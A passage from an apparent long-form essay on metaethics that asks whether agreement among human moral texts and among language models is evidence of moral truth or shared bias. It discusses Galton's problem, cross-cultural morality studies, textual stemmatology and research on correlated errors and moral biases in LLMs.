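Constructivists disagree about how much depends on people's starting values. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must, to be consistent, value humanity in themselves and others. If that is right, the truth about promises follows from what it is to be a rational agent, and moral text resembles the written working of a mathematical problem. Sharon Street replies that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wanted above all to maximise suffering, would have reason to torture people. On her account, everything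 written about promises could be good evidence of what most of its readers have reason to do without being evidence of what Caligula has reason to do.

If a society's values help determine what is right, language models could also help make their own verdicts true. Suppose people began to take their views about deathbed promises from models, and those views became part of what the society valued. The models' agreement would then help make those views true, much as a prediction of a bank run can cause one.

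### Error theory

An error theorist thinks that moral judgements are claims about the world, and that none of them are true. The view is usually compared to atheism. An atheist thinks "God loves you" is a genuine claim about the world, but an untrue one because there is no God. J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory", argued that moral claims imply demands on us that exist independently of what we want. He thought nothing in our scientific understanding of the world suggests that such demands exist. "She did wrong" implies such a demand on the daughter, so on this view it is untrue. That doesn't mean the sale was morally permissible, because on this view nothing is morally permissible either.

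For a convinced error theorist, the probability that the daughter did wrong is zero, and no amount of agreement can raise it. For someone who is merely unsure about error theory, agreement can raise the probability only up to a limit, as with jurors who share the same evidence. Suppose we give error theory a 20% chance of being true, and expect models trained on human text to condemn the daughter whether it is true or not. Their agreement then leaves the 20% unchanged, so the probability that she did wrong can't exceed 80%, however many models condemn her.

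Agreement could raise confidence above the limit only if it were more likely when there are moral truths than when there are none. Philosophers dispute even whether agreement counts for or against moral realism. They have used moral disagreement both against realism and in support of it, and Hanno Sauer argues that widespread agreement counts against it.

Error theorists disagree about what to do with moral talk once they have rejected it. Abolitionists would largely give it up. Fictionalists would keep saying "she did wrong" without asserting it, much as we say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. This comparison gives text surprising authority, because Conan Doyle's stories make it true *in the fiction* that Holmes lived there. But a fictionalist needs a reason to keep this moral fiction rather than another. If the reason is that the fiction helps people live together, moral text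 could mislead us about how much it helps and whom it helps.

### Expressivism

Expressivists deny that moral judgements describe the world. On A. J. Ayer's early version, someone who says that stealing money is wrong is in effect exclaiming "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, people who all condemn the daughter are expressing the same disapproval, like a crowd booing a player. We can ask what caused their disapproval, but it is neither true nor false, so it can't be evidence of a truth.

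A language model's verdict is odder still, since the model may have no disapproval to express. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) looked at two familiar dilemmas. In one, someone can save several people by pulling a lever that diverts a threat towards one person. In the other, they can do so by pushing one person off a footbridge. Most of the models treated pushing as morally different, and cited intention, rights and the wrongness of using a person as a means. Since models have no bodily aversion to pushing anybody, the study suggests that they learned the distinction from how people write about using force in person, and that safety training may have reinforced it. An expressivist could say that people's judgements about the footbridge express an aversion and that the models' answers record those expressions.

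Most expressivists today want to allow that moral judgements can be mistaken. Simon Blackburn suggests that when I worry that my disapproval of the daughter is a mistake, I am worrying that I would lose it if I became, say, better informed, more imaginative or more coherent. Evidence then has a new role, which is to improve my outlook in these ways. Reading what dying people feel when they have to trust others might strengthen my disapproval, and learning that fathers have used such promises to control their daughters might weaken it. Moral text informs me when it improves my outlook, and prejudices me when it leaves me with attitudes that would not survive that improvement.

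Egan objects in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this account protects each of us from one kind of mistake. I can suppose that your deepest moral attitudes would survive every improvement and still be wrong, but not that mine would. Gamester (2022) develops Blackburn's proposal in *Fallibility without Facts* and answers that when two reasonable outlooks disagree at the most fundamental level, it is indeterminate which is correct. Neither of us is then determinately wrong, so I have no special protection. Similarly, if two bodies of moral text led to reasonable outlooks that disagreed at this level, neither would determinately be the prejudiced one.

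### A whole society in the wrong

The realist's main complaint about these views is that a whole society can be wrong about morality. Imagine a country where everyone, daughters included, believes that a father's dying wish binds his daughter for life, even if he forbids her to marry, and where nobody has written otherwise. A realist says that the custom may still be wrong, because objective facts are the ones we can all be wrong about. The simplest form of relativism implies that the daughters really are bound.

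The daughters learned the custom from people they depended on, and perhaps had never heard of a woman who lived well without following it. For a constructivist who appeals to idealised agreement, the custom is wrong if the daughters could reasonably reject it once they were informed and free, even though nobody in the country thinks it is wrong.

The difficulty with this answer is that any act would provoke endless hypothetical reactions, as *Moral Anti-Realism* points out. Drunken Vikings might cheer the sale of the house, while medieval samurai might think it dishonourable. A constructivist has to explain why the daughter should care what idealised strangers would agree to, but not what the Vikings would think. It is easier to see why she should care what an idealised version of herself would think, but her idealised self and her father's might disagree, and the truth would again be relative.

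The word "reasonably" raises a further difficulty. Scanlon does not think that agreement determines what counts as a reason, so everyone in the country could be wrong about whether a daughter's wish to marry is a good reason to reject the custom. The original question of whether agreement reflects shared evidence or shared bias therefore still applies to judgements about reasons.

If moral facts don't depend on us at all, as realism holds, nothing guarantees that we have any way to know them. A realist can say that the whole country is mistaken, but still has to explain how anybody, inside it or outside, came to know better.

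### Informed and unforced

For constructivists, and for many relativists and expressivists, we can restate the question about evidence and bias as whether the condemnations in moral text tend to match what people would condemn if they were informed and under no pressure. If they do, the text is shared evidence in a revised sense. It is shared bias if the same condemnations would appear whatever such people thought.

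Text can be good evidence of what people would agree to on reflection, even though a hypothetical agreement cannot cause anyone to write anything. The needs and experiences of real people influence what gets written and also help determine what those people would accept on reflection. They are a common cause, like the cyanide purchase, which affected both the murder and the jurors' opinions.

Much of the evidence against past prejudices is equally relevant to the old question and the new one. The advertisements for runaway slaves corrected what readers believed about slavery, so they bear on what *informed* people would accept. Mill's complaint that women had been brought up to please men gives reason to doubt that their agreement was *unforced*. A realist and a constructivist could examine the same library for signs of ignorance and pressure and often reach the same conclusion.

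Constructivists and realists would disagree about errors that no amount of information or freedom would correct. Animals, for example, cannot take part in an agreement, and people who knew everything about slaughterhouses and feared nobody might still accept killing animals for food. Some constructivists would have to conclude that this is permissible. A realist could reply that all of those people were wrong, and that the text that predicted their verdict so well was prejudiced.

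## Whether the human authors were independent witnesses

Language models that only pass on human moral text can't give us more evidence about right and wrong than the text does, however many of them agree. How much evidence the text gives depends on how its authors came to agree. If writers in China, Rome and West Africa each worked out for themselves that people should keep their promises, they count as many witnesses, but they may count as only one if they all got the idea from the same source. The shared-evidence view is therefore much stronger if the authors reached their views independently, and signs of copying support the view that the text transmits prejudice. A constructivist would also ask how the copying happened, because a code that people adopted after argument has a better claim on them than one that an army imposed.

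### Galton's problem

The anthropologist Edward Tylor collected the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and, in an 1889 paper, counted how often one custom went with another. In 65 of these peoples, husbands lived permanently with the wife's family. In 45, a husband and his wife's relatives ceremonially avoided each other. If the two customs were unrelated, about eight peoples would have had both. Tylor found 14, and concluded that the customs were connected.

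The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these peoples might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". If ten of the 14 peoples descended from one tribe that already had both customs, Tylor had only five separate cases. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

Moral attitudes can travel in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement describes research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why some kinds of violence are more common among white Southerners than white Northerners in the United States. They attribute the difference to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers of the South descended from herders in places such as Scotland, where a man's reputation for retaliating protected his cattle. If a Scottish herder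 and a Southern lawyer both thought that an insult called for a fight, they would not be independent witnesses, because their belief would have a common source.

The simplest correction is to choose societies that had little to do with each other. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White assembled a sample of 186 societies, each from a different cultural province. Anthropologists can also check statistically whether two customs still go together after allowing for each society's neighbours and linguistic relatives. Since the 1990s some have used a method from biology. They draw a family tree of societies, usually based on their languages, and estimate which customs the ancestors had. They then count how often a custom arose along the branches instead of how many societies have it now, so ten peoples who inherited a custom from one ancestor count once. The method works less well when peoples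 borrow customs from unrelated neighbours, because borrowing does not follow the tree.

None of these corrections removes the effect of similar circumstances. Suppose herders on two continents, who had never heard of each other, both came to admire retaliation because cattle are easy to steal. Galton's objection would not apply. Their agreement would be good evidence that retaliation is useful to herders. It would also be evidence that retaliation is right, but only if what is useful tends to be right.

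### Seven morals in 60 societies, and in 256

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse think that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 2019 they published a test of this prediction on 60 societies. They searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics and found 3,460 paragraphs from about 600 sources. These contained 962 judgements of the seven behaviours as good or bad, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of anyone. They may have valued bravery, another of the seven,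 above respect for property.

The 60 societies belong to a standard sample with one well-documented society from each of 60 culture areas. Sampling this way makes it less likely that the societies copied their morals from each other, and Curry and colleagues also checked that the seven morals appeared about equally often in different regions of the world. A family tree of the societies would have added little, because that method traces differences between societies and 961 of the 962 judgements were favourable. Approval of helping relatives could have arisen separately in all 60 societies, or they could all have inherited it from people who lived before humans spread out of Africa.

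Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the study to 256 societies in 2024 by adding the other 196 in the archive. A computer counted words from a dictionary they had built for the seven morals, and they checked its counts against the earlier hand coding. They again found most of the morals in most societies, in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. A word count shows that a passage about morality mentioned property or courage, which is weaker evidence than a human reader's judgement that people approved of either.

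The extra societies may also add less than their number suggests, because nobody chose them to be unrelated. If every pair of n societies has the same correlation ρ, averaging over all of them gives as much information as averaging over

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 60 societies are worth 8.7 independent societies and 256 are worth 9.7. Even thousands would be worth fewer than ten. The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, and real societies resemble their neighbours more than they resemble peoples on other continents, so a carefully spread sample of 60 could be worth more than a larger one full of neighbours.

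Other features of the studies make agreement easier to find. Ethnographers wrote the sources, and people with similar training may have similar ideas about what belongs in a passage on ethics. Some of the seven descriptions also imply approval, since it is hard to call a division of goods fair and still disapprove of it.

The list also leaves out much about how to treat outsiders. A raiding party that burns a neighbouring village may be brave, obedient and generous to its own side. Agreement on the seven morals is evidence of how people think they should treat those they cooperate with, but much weaker evidence about the treatment of outsiders, on which moral text has arguably been least reliable.

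Evolved human psychology could be a common cause of moral agreement across all societies, even those that had no contact. Klenk (2018), in *Third factor explanations and disagreement in metaethics*, gives an example that evolution may explain, the widespread judgement that parents have most reason to support their own children. Whether such a cause is shared evidence or shared bias depends on whether the attitudes that helped our ancestors survive tend to be correct.

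### Huemer's argument from moral progress

Common ancestry can't easily explain why people have come to reject what their ancestors believed. Michael Huemer, who also proved the theorem about witnesses with no credibility, argued in 2016 that moral truth explains it. Societies around the world have moved towards what he calls liberal values: they treat people more as equals, respect individual dignity more, and are more opposed to needless violence and coercion. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) lists the trends Huemer cites, including the decline of war and murder since prehistory, the abandonment of torture in many countries, the outlawing of slavery, and the spread of democracy.

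Huemer argues by ruling out other explanations. Genes change too slowly to explain why the United States gave up legal segregation in the 1960s. Culture explains how a child learns that slavery is wrong, but he thinks it doesn't explain why so many different trends fit a single moral outlook. Reasoning alone is not enough either. Someone who respects the interests of her own tribe can conclude that she should respect outsiders' interests too, but only if she accepts that there is no morally relevant difference between the two groups, and logic does not provide that premise.

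Huemer's own explanation is that people can grasp moral truths by intuition, roughly as they grasp mathematical ones, though bias and dogma often prevent it. In his view, a few reformers are less biased than everyone around them, their views spread, and over centuries societies move closer to the truth. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes him as saying that liberalism has triumphed "[b]ecause liberalism is correct."

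Huemer grants that many people condemn slavery only because they were brought up to. By his own account, they are not independent witnesses, and much of the evidence comes from the reformers and from whatever persuaded others to follow them.

People can be persuaded for reasons unrelated to the truth. Hassan describes a 1936 experiment in which Muzafer Sherif showed people a still spot of light in a dark room. The light seemed to move, and people at first saw very different movements, but their answers converged when they had to describe what they saw to a group. Hassan also points out that a people whose land is occupied may lose the means to preserve its own moral views. The survivors' grandchildren may then sincerely agree with the occupiers, but their agreement is weak evidence that the occupiers were right.

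### Self-interest

In 2020, Nathan Cofnas proposed an explanation of the liberal trend that does not require moral truth. Arvan (2021) sets it out in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*. On this account, early human groups, like chimpanzee groups, had dominant males at the top. Several hundred thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers overthrew them and established equality, at least among men. Farming brought hierarchy back. Most people in a hierarchy are not at the top and dislike being abused, so they resist and demand better treatment. As societies grow richer and less violent, people find it easier to sympathise with one another, which pushes them further towards liberalism.

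Cofnas does not claim that this refutes realism. If people would have shifted towards liberal values whether or not those values were true, the shift is not evidence either way.

On this account, oppressed people in unconnected societies could make the same demand without copying one another. They would pass Galton's test, but a shared interest would explain their agreement. Still, an interest in the verdict does not make someone a bad witness. An enslaved woman who condemns slavery stands to gain from its abolition, but she also knows better than her owner what slavery is like. Cofnas needs to show that her self-interest would lead her to condemn slavery even if it were not wrong, and whether he can show this depends on what makes things wrong.

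Arvan makes a version of this point. He accepts that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for *robust* moral realism, on which moral truths are facts that we can't reduce to any other kind. But on another view, with roots in Thomas Hobbes, moral truths are truths about what it is rational for people to do given their own ends. If liberal societies serve almost everyone's ends in the long run, people who pursue their interests are moving towards the moral truth, and their convergence is evidence for it. Arvan thinks this holds for oppressors too, because the people they oppress eventually rebel, which harms the oppressors' own interests.

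One problem is that the long run can take generations. Many slave owners died rich and respected generations before abolition, and many slaves died in failed revolts. It is hard to see how abolition served the ends of either group. Arvan can reply that a person's ends may include sympathy for others, but then an owner who felt no sympathy would have had no such reason to free anyone. Arvan calls his view realism because people can be mistaken about what serves their ends, but it is closer to Sharon Street's constructivism because it depends on what people value.

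### One history or many

Hopster's main objection to Huemer is a form of Galton's. The trends and societies did not develop separately, which makes the coincidence less striking. Opponents of slavery and opponents of racism were often fighting the same practice. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and the Indian independence movement inspired others. Countries also became alike in non-moral ways, such as wealth, industry and schooling, and so faced similar problems. Many also drew similar lessons from the Second World War.

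Hopster thinks the details fit this explanation better than Huemer's. People had argued against slavery long before abolition, so a new insight can't have ended it. He cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues from historical sources that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Hopster thinks a demand for consistency largely explains why people came to accept the premise that outsiders matter as much as members of the tribe. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat, for example, feels pressure to find a relevant difference or change her mind. He admits that people could also become consistent by caring less about dogs, so he relies on historical experience to explain the direction of the change.

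These arguments greatly reduce the number of separate witnesses, but they do not show that nobody discovered anything. Germs exist, even though the germ theory of disease also spread through trade, empire and schooling and needed new technology before most people would accept it. But doctors who learned the theory from others could then test it, whereas a country that copied its neighbour's constitution may not have tested anything.

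Hopster argues that moral views change when a society lets more kinds of people take part in moral discussion, and cites research by Elizabeth Anderson on how including previously excluded groups changed views about slavery, racism and sexism. He counts this in favour of antirealism because new participants bring new attitudes. But a realist would expect the same change if the earlier discussion had left out the people who knew most about the harm. When former slaves began to publish and lecture, they added observations as well as attitudes. We can't tell from this history which explanation is right, and a realist and a constructivist could both welcome it.

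### Whether agreement could count against moral truth

In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) reverses the usual argument about disagreement. Critics of moral realism often say that if there were moral facts independent of our minds, people would disagree about morality less than they do. Sauer argues that realism is false because such facts should lead us to expect a lot of disagreement, and we find little.

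One could support the first step with examples from science. The causes of disease and the fact that fire burns are both independent of what anyone thinks. People had wildly different theories about disease for thousands of years, but they have always agreed that fire burns. Agreement depends on how hard a fact is to find out. A blog post with the same title as Sauer's paper, *The Argument from Agreement* (2020), objects that realism by itself predicts nothing about how much people will agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry makes the same point about the argument from disagreement. To get a prediction, we have to add an assumption about how well people can find out moral facts. The philosopher David Wiggins supplied one, that people will converge on a true claim in favourable circumstances, and with it realism predicts agreement rather than disagreement.

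Probability makes Sauer's task clearer. Agreement changes the odds on realism by the factor

P(agreement, given realism) / P(agreement, given antirealism)

and for agreement to count against realism, this has to be less than 1. Suppose that the need to cooperate would lead most societies to condemn theft within the group, with a probability of 0.9, even if there were no moral facts. Societies need to cooperate just as much if there are moral facts, so the probability should still be about 0.9 and the factor about 1. To bring it below 1, Sauer needs realists to say that people form their moral beliefs mainly by a difficult enquiry in which they often go astray. Huemer says something like that about the past. A realist who thinks that the basic facts are easy to see, or that cooperation also shapes what people believe, does not have to expect more disagreement than we find.

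Sauer's claim that there is little disagreement is also open to question. Klenk argues from ethnographic research that people agree on a varied set of moral beliefs, and Curry's results, though limited, support him. But people disagree about abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Brandt concluded that the Hopi of Arizona and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes, and that different beliefs about the facts did not explain the difference. People may agree that theft is wrong and disagree about euthanasia because some moral questions are easier than others. We would also expect this pattern if morality were a set of rules for cooperation, because a society can function with many different rules about euthanasia but not without rules about property.

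### Open to the same doubts

Few authors could count as independent if that meant never having read or heard one another. Uppsala University's *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, the plan for a 2021–2024 research project on agreement, suggests a less demanding standard, by which people's beliefs are independent *to the extent that* they are not open to the same doubts about reliability. They might rest on different data, methods or background assumptions. If several people reach a conclusion in different ways, an objection to one way does not remove the support from the others.

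This explains why a guru's followers add no further evidence, since any doubt about the guru applies equally to them. It also fits Barnett's chicken example, where a doubt about strutting would apply to all of the millions but not to Dawn.

Applied to moral text, the proposal makes independence depend on the claim as well as on the authors. If a slave owner and a man who had escaped from slavery both cited the Bible for the same moral rule, a doubt about scripture would apply to both. But when the owner's newspaper advertisement and the fugitive's memoir both describe scars from whipping, we can't dismiss them with one objection, because the fugitive had a motive to exaggerate the cruelty and the owner had a motive to hide it.

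The standard also allows for agreement reached through argument. The philosopher David Estlund, whom the Uppsala plan cites, distinguishes communication from deference. If I listen to you and then judge for myself, I may become a better witness, whereas if I adopt your opinion blindly, I add nothing to it. *Value of Independence between Experts* similarly argues that groups of experts who think for themselves make better use of their different perspectives.

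Hopster uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of dependence. Countries negotiated it at the United Nations rather than arriving at it independently, and the UN adopted it in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. But delegates also made contributions of their own. Hansa Mehta of India objected to the phrase "all men", and as a result the final text says that all *human beings* are born free and equal. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no delegates, so the vote was a weaker test than it would have been with them.

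The Uppsala plan leaves difficult questions open, including what makes two doubts the same and whether this kind of independence is evidence that a belief is true or only makes it safer to hold. Some of the same doubts apply to any two people, if only because both are human. To decide how much weight to give their agreement, we would need to know how serious each shared doubt is, and the plan doesn't include a way to measure that.

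Some doubts apply to every author. Everyone who has discussed what we owe to future generations lived before them and could gain by leaving them the burdens. Uppsala University's *Hidden Convergence in Ethics* describes a current project, led by Folke Tersman, on whether rival traditions in moral philosophy are moving closer together without our noticing. Future generations are one of the problems that have forced all of these traditions to change. If the traditions started from different principles and came to agree about future people, a doubt about one tradition's principles would not undermine the others. They would still share the doubt about self-interest, which would be most serious if they agreed that the living may do as they please. Self-interest would be a poor explanation if they agreed that the living must make large sacrifices.

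## Whether models share moral errors, and where in training these arise

Editors of ancient books seldom have the author's own manuscript, so they need to work out which of the later copies descend from which. They treat shared mistakes, but not shared correct readings, as evidence of a shared source. Paolo Chiesa explains this rule in the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), edited by Philipp Roelli, using three manuscripts of Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius. The manuscripts now in London and Valenciennes share some mistakes, which suggests that both descend from a lost copy that already contained them. The oldest manuscript, in St Gallen, garbles a phrase that the other two have right, so neither of them derives from it. The many lines that all three have right are not evidence of how the manuscripts are related, because any careful copyist would have got those lines right.

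The rule follows from probability. Suppose a copyist makes a particular slip once in 1,000 copyings. Two people copying the original separately will both make it about once in a million times. If they both use the same earlier copy, they will share the slip whenever that copy has it, about once in 1,000 times. A common source therefore makes a shared slip about 1,000 times as likely, but a shared correct reading only about 1.001 times as likely. Easy slips are much weaker evidence. If half of all copyists would make the same slip, a common source makes it only two or three times as likely to appear in both copies. Editors therefore look for mistakes that copyists could not easily correct or make independently, as the University of Zurich's *Error, indicative or significant* explains. Some editors give each mistake a weight instead of sorting mistakes into two classes.

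Max (1986), in *Plagiarized Errors and Molecular Genetics*, applies the rule to DNA. He starts with a 1941 lawsuit over two chemistry textbooks. They were bound to be similar because they described the same chemistry, but one also repeated the other's errors, and the court ruled that its author had copied. Humans and chimpanzees likewise share many working genes, which a creationist could attribute to a designer giving similar bodies similar parts. But they also seem to have the same useless copy of an antibody gene at the same place in their DNA. A common ancestor can explain this, but a shared purpose can't, because the copy does nothing.

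Editors call any departure from the original an error, even a deliberate improvement. This usage helps with moral verdicts because a language model can depart from the moral truth, which is in dispute, or from the human text it learned from, which we can examine. If models from several companies depart from human opinion in the same direction, the text is unlikely to be the source of that shared departure, whether or not the departure is a mistake.

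### Shared errors where the answers are known

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, most of them through their answers to multiple-choice exam questions. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to each question. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

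Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An editor who found this many shared errors in two manuscripts would conclude that one derives from the other or both from a third.

Most pairs have no such history, and coming from the same company explains little of their resemblance. On Helm, it raised agreement on errors by about two percentage points, and accuracy mattered more. According to the study's regression, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong.

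Some of this agreement could arise without a common source. Exam writers choose wrong answers that look right, so even students who had never met would often choose the same one. Some of the answer keys are also wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam set behind Helm's figures, contain an error. When the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the correct answer, and the comparison will count this as a shared mistake, which would make their errors look more alike than they are.

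Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer. If the models had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong together on less than one item. They were all wrong on 51, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer.

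The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. The formula used earlier for related societies then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding any number of similar models would not raise this above about 2.6. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people from the 100 human verdicts, and these were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on three sets of sentences.

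Hard items also make independent judges err together. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, and difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. But an item can be hard for language models without being hard for people, so some of the remaining correlation may come from difficulty.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to explain why. If two models wrongly accept proportions p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the proportion that both accept is

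p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. Reducing the correlation to zero would still leave the 4%, and a less accurate second model can cancel the gain from a lower correlation.

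Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from a simple classifier applied to each model's internal activity rather than its written answers. With another classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

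Forecasting allows a more direct comparison with human error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure overstates how far the models make the same mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Every forecaster's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome. Two people who knew nothing about the events and answered close to 50% each time would have errors with a correlation above 0.9.

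A bias in the same direction is harder to explain away, and all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their biases across five subjects also had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT came out. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text, but with only five subjects, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

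### How far models agree about morals

The measure that Kim and colleagues used doesn't help with moral questions that have only two possible answers, because any two models that are both wrong will give the same answer. These shared mistakes are like slips that copyists easily make independently, and only a consistent pattern over many questions would suggest a common source.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 687 scenarios with an obviously better option, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 without one. Most models made the obvious choice in the easy scenarios and were uncertain in the hard ones. Seven had clear preferences even in the hard ones, including four commercial models (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2). These four models' preferences correlated with each other at 0.75 or higher, but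 at 0.28 or lower with those of a cluster of mostly open models. For example, all four chose not to help a terminally ill mother end her life, and to continue a revolution against an oppressive regime although people would die.

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) found much less agreement. The researchers gave seven models 10,826 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. In one case, a woman had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister. Two models blamed the woman, two blamed the sister, two blamed neither and one blamed both.

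Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement. Pairs of models scored between −0.64 and 0.33. Most models agreed far more with themselves when asked again, scoring up to 0.89.

Much of the disagreement arises because each model consistently favors certain labels. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of cases, while Mistral blamed both people or neither in 75%. The scale also makes agreement look low when one answer dominates. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 each sided with the writer in nearly nine out of ten cases, so they would have agreed in about 77% of cases by chance. Their score of 0.33 corresponds to agreement in about 85% of cases, not far below the 91% that Machidon and colleagues found for leading models on simpler cases, where most of the agreement may also arise because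 one answer was much more common. The small open models in the 2025 study are also long out of date.

The seven models did better as a group. The more of them blamed the writer, or sided with the writer, the larger the share of Reddit users who did the same. This fits the idea that each model learned something from human opinion but adds its own distortion, and that these distortions partly cancel.

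Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, looked for distortions that do not cancel. He asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Models and people ranked the kinds of behaviour in roughly the same order. But the models generally rated cruelty, cheating and bullying people out of their choices as worse than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and degrading acts as less bad. The gap was largest for disloyalty, such as joking with competitors about your company's bad year. Models from the same company gave similar ratings. For nearly every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, showing more concern for care and fairness and less for loyalty and authority.

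An editor would look for a shared departure of this kind. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Research's survey of the field, reports a similar one from a study of 20 models and 1,730 dilemmas in which both options are defensible. The models put truth before loyalty 93% of the time. Kirgis suggests that companies train models for honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty, but he could not test this.

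The models also cite a narrower range of values than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the values that models and people cited when judging 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum. The ten most common values made up 82% of the models' mentions and 35% of the people's. Averaging drops rare values, which may explain some of this narrowing.

### Four candidates for a shared moral error

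Some of the clearest mistakes in the 2023 study concern games. In one scenario, you can deal yourself better cards from the bottom of the deck. In another, you can take a shortcut in a marathon without anyone noticing. In each case, at least seven of the 28 models strongly favoured cheating, which hardly any moral theory would defend. Scherrer and colleagues found several such cases, often involving sports or games, but most models still chose to play fair. Someone might deny that these were *moral* errors, since much writing about games is about how to win, and a weak model could have imitated it without weighing right and wrong.

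A better-known candidate is *omission bias*, a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. In the usual example, many people would rather not give a vaccine that would kill five children in 10,000, even though it would prevent a disease that would kill ten. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared the moral advice of leading chatbots with that of Americans. In their first study, 285 people and four models answered 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where breaking a moral rule would do more good than keeping it, the models showed a stronger omission bias, advising people to do nothing more often than the human participants did.

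*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) also describes a second study, with 474 people, which found another bias in the models, a tendency to answer "no" more often than "yes". Most of the models therefore changed their advice when the same choice was reworded, while people did not. A third study found both biases again in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

A bias toward answering "no" is easy to confuse with omission bias, a preference for inaction. Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time, both to "Should I act?" and to "Should I refrain?" It advises inaction 90% of the time with the first wording and 10% with the second, which averages to 50%. This model has no omission bias, but a researcher who used only the first wording would think it had a severe one. If the model instead answered "no" to the second question 30% of the time, it would advise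 inaction 70% of the time with that wording and 80% on average, which would show a real omission bias.

The "no" bias is the strongest candidate for a moral error whichever moral theory is true. If someone has to do one of two things, advice against both is useless, and if the advice changes with the wording, at least one version of it is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to find errors without an answer key. They ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger, and if it says yes to both, one of its answers must be wrong. Someone could defend answering "no" to both moral questions by reading "should" as "am I obliged to", since there may be no obligation either to act or to refrain, and an error theorist would say that nothing is obligatory. But people who ask for advice usually want to know which option is better.

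Whether omission bias is an error depends on moral theory. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, thinks it is a mistake in people and a worse one in models. Many other philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. They could say that the models exaggerate the difference, or that most people understate it. The subtitle of *OMIT the Action* (2026), a recent study of the bias in language models, describes a measure that does not vary with framing, under philosophical disagreement. Whichever view is right, models from several companies depart from human opinion in the same way, by showing a stronger omission bias.

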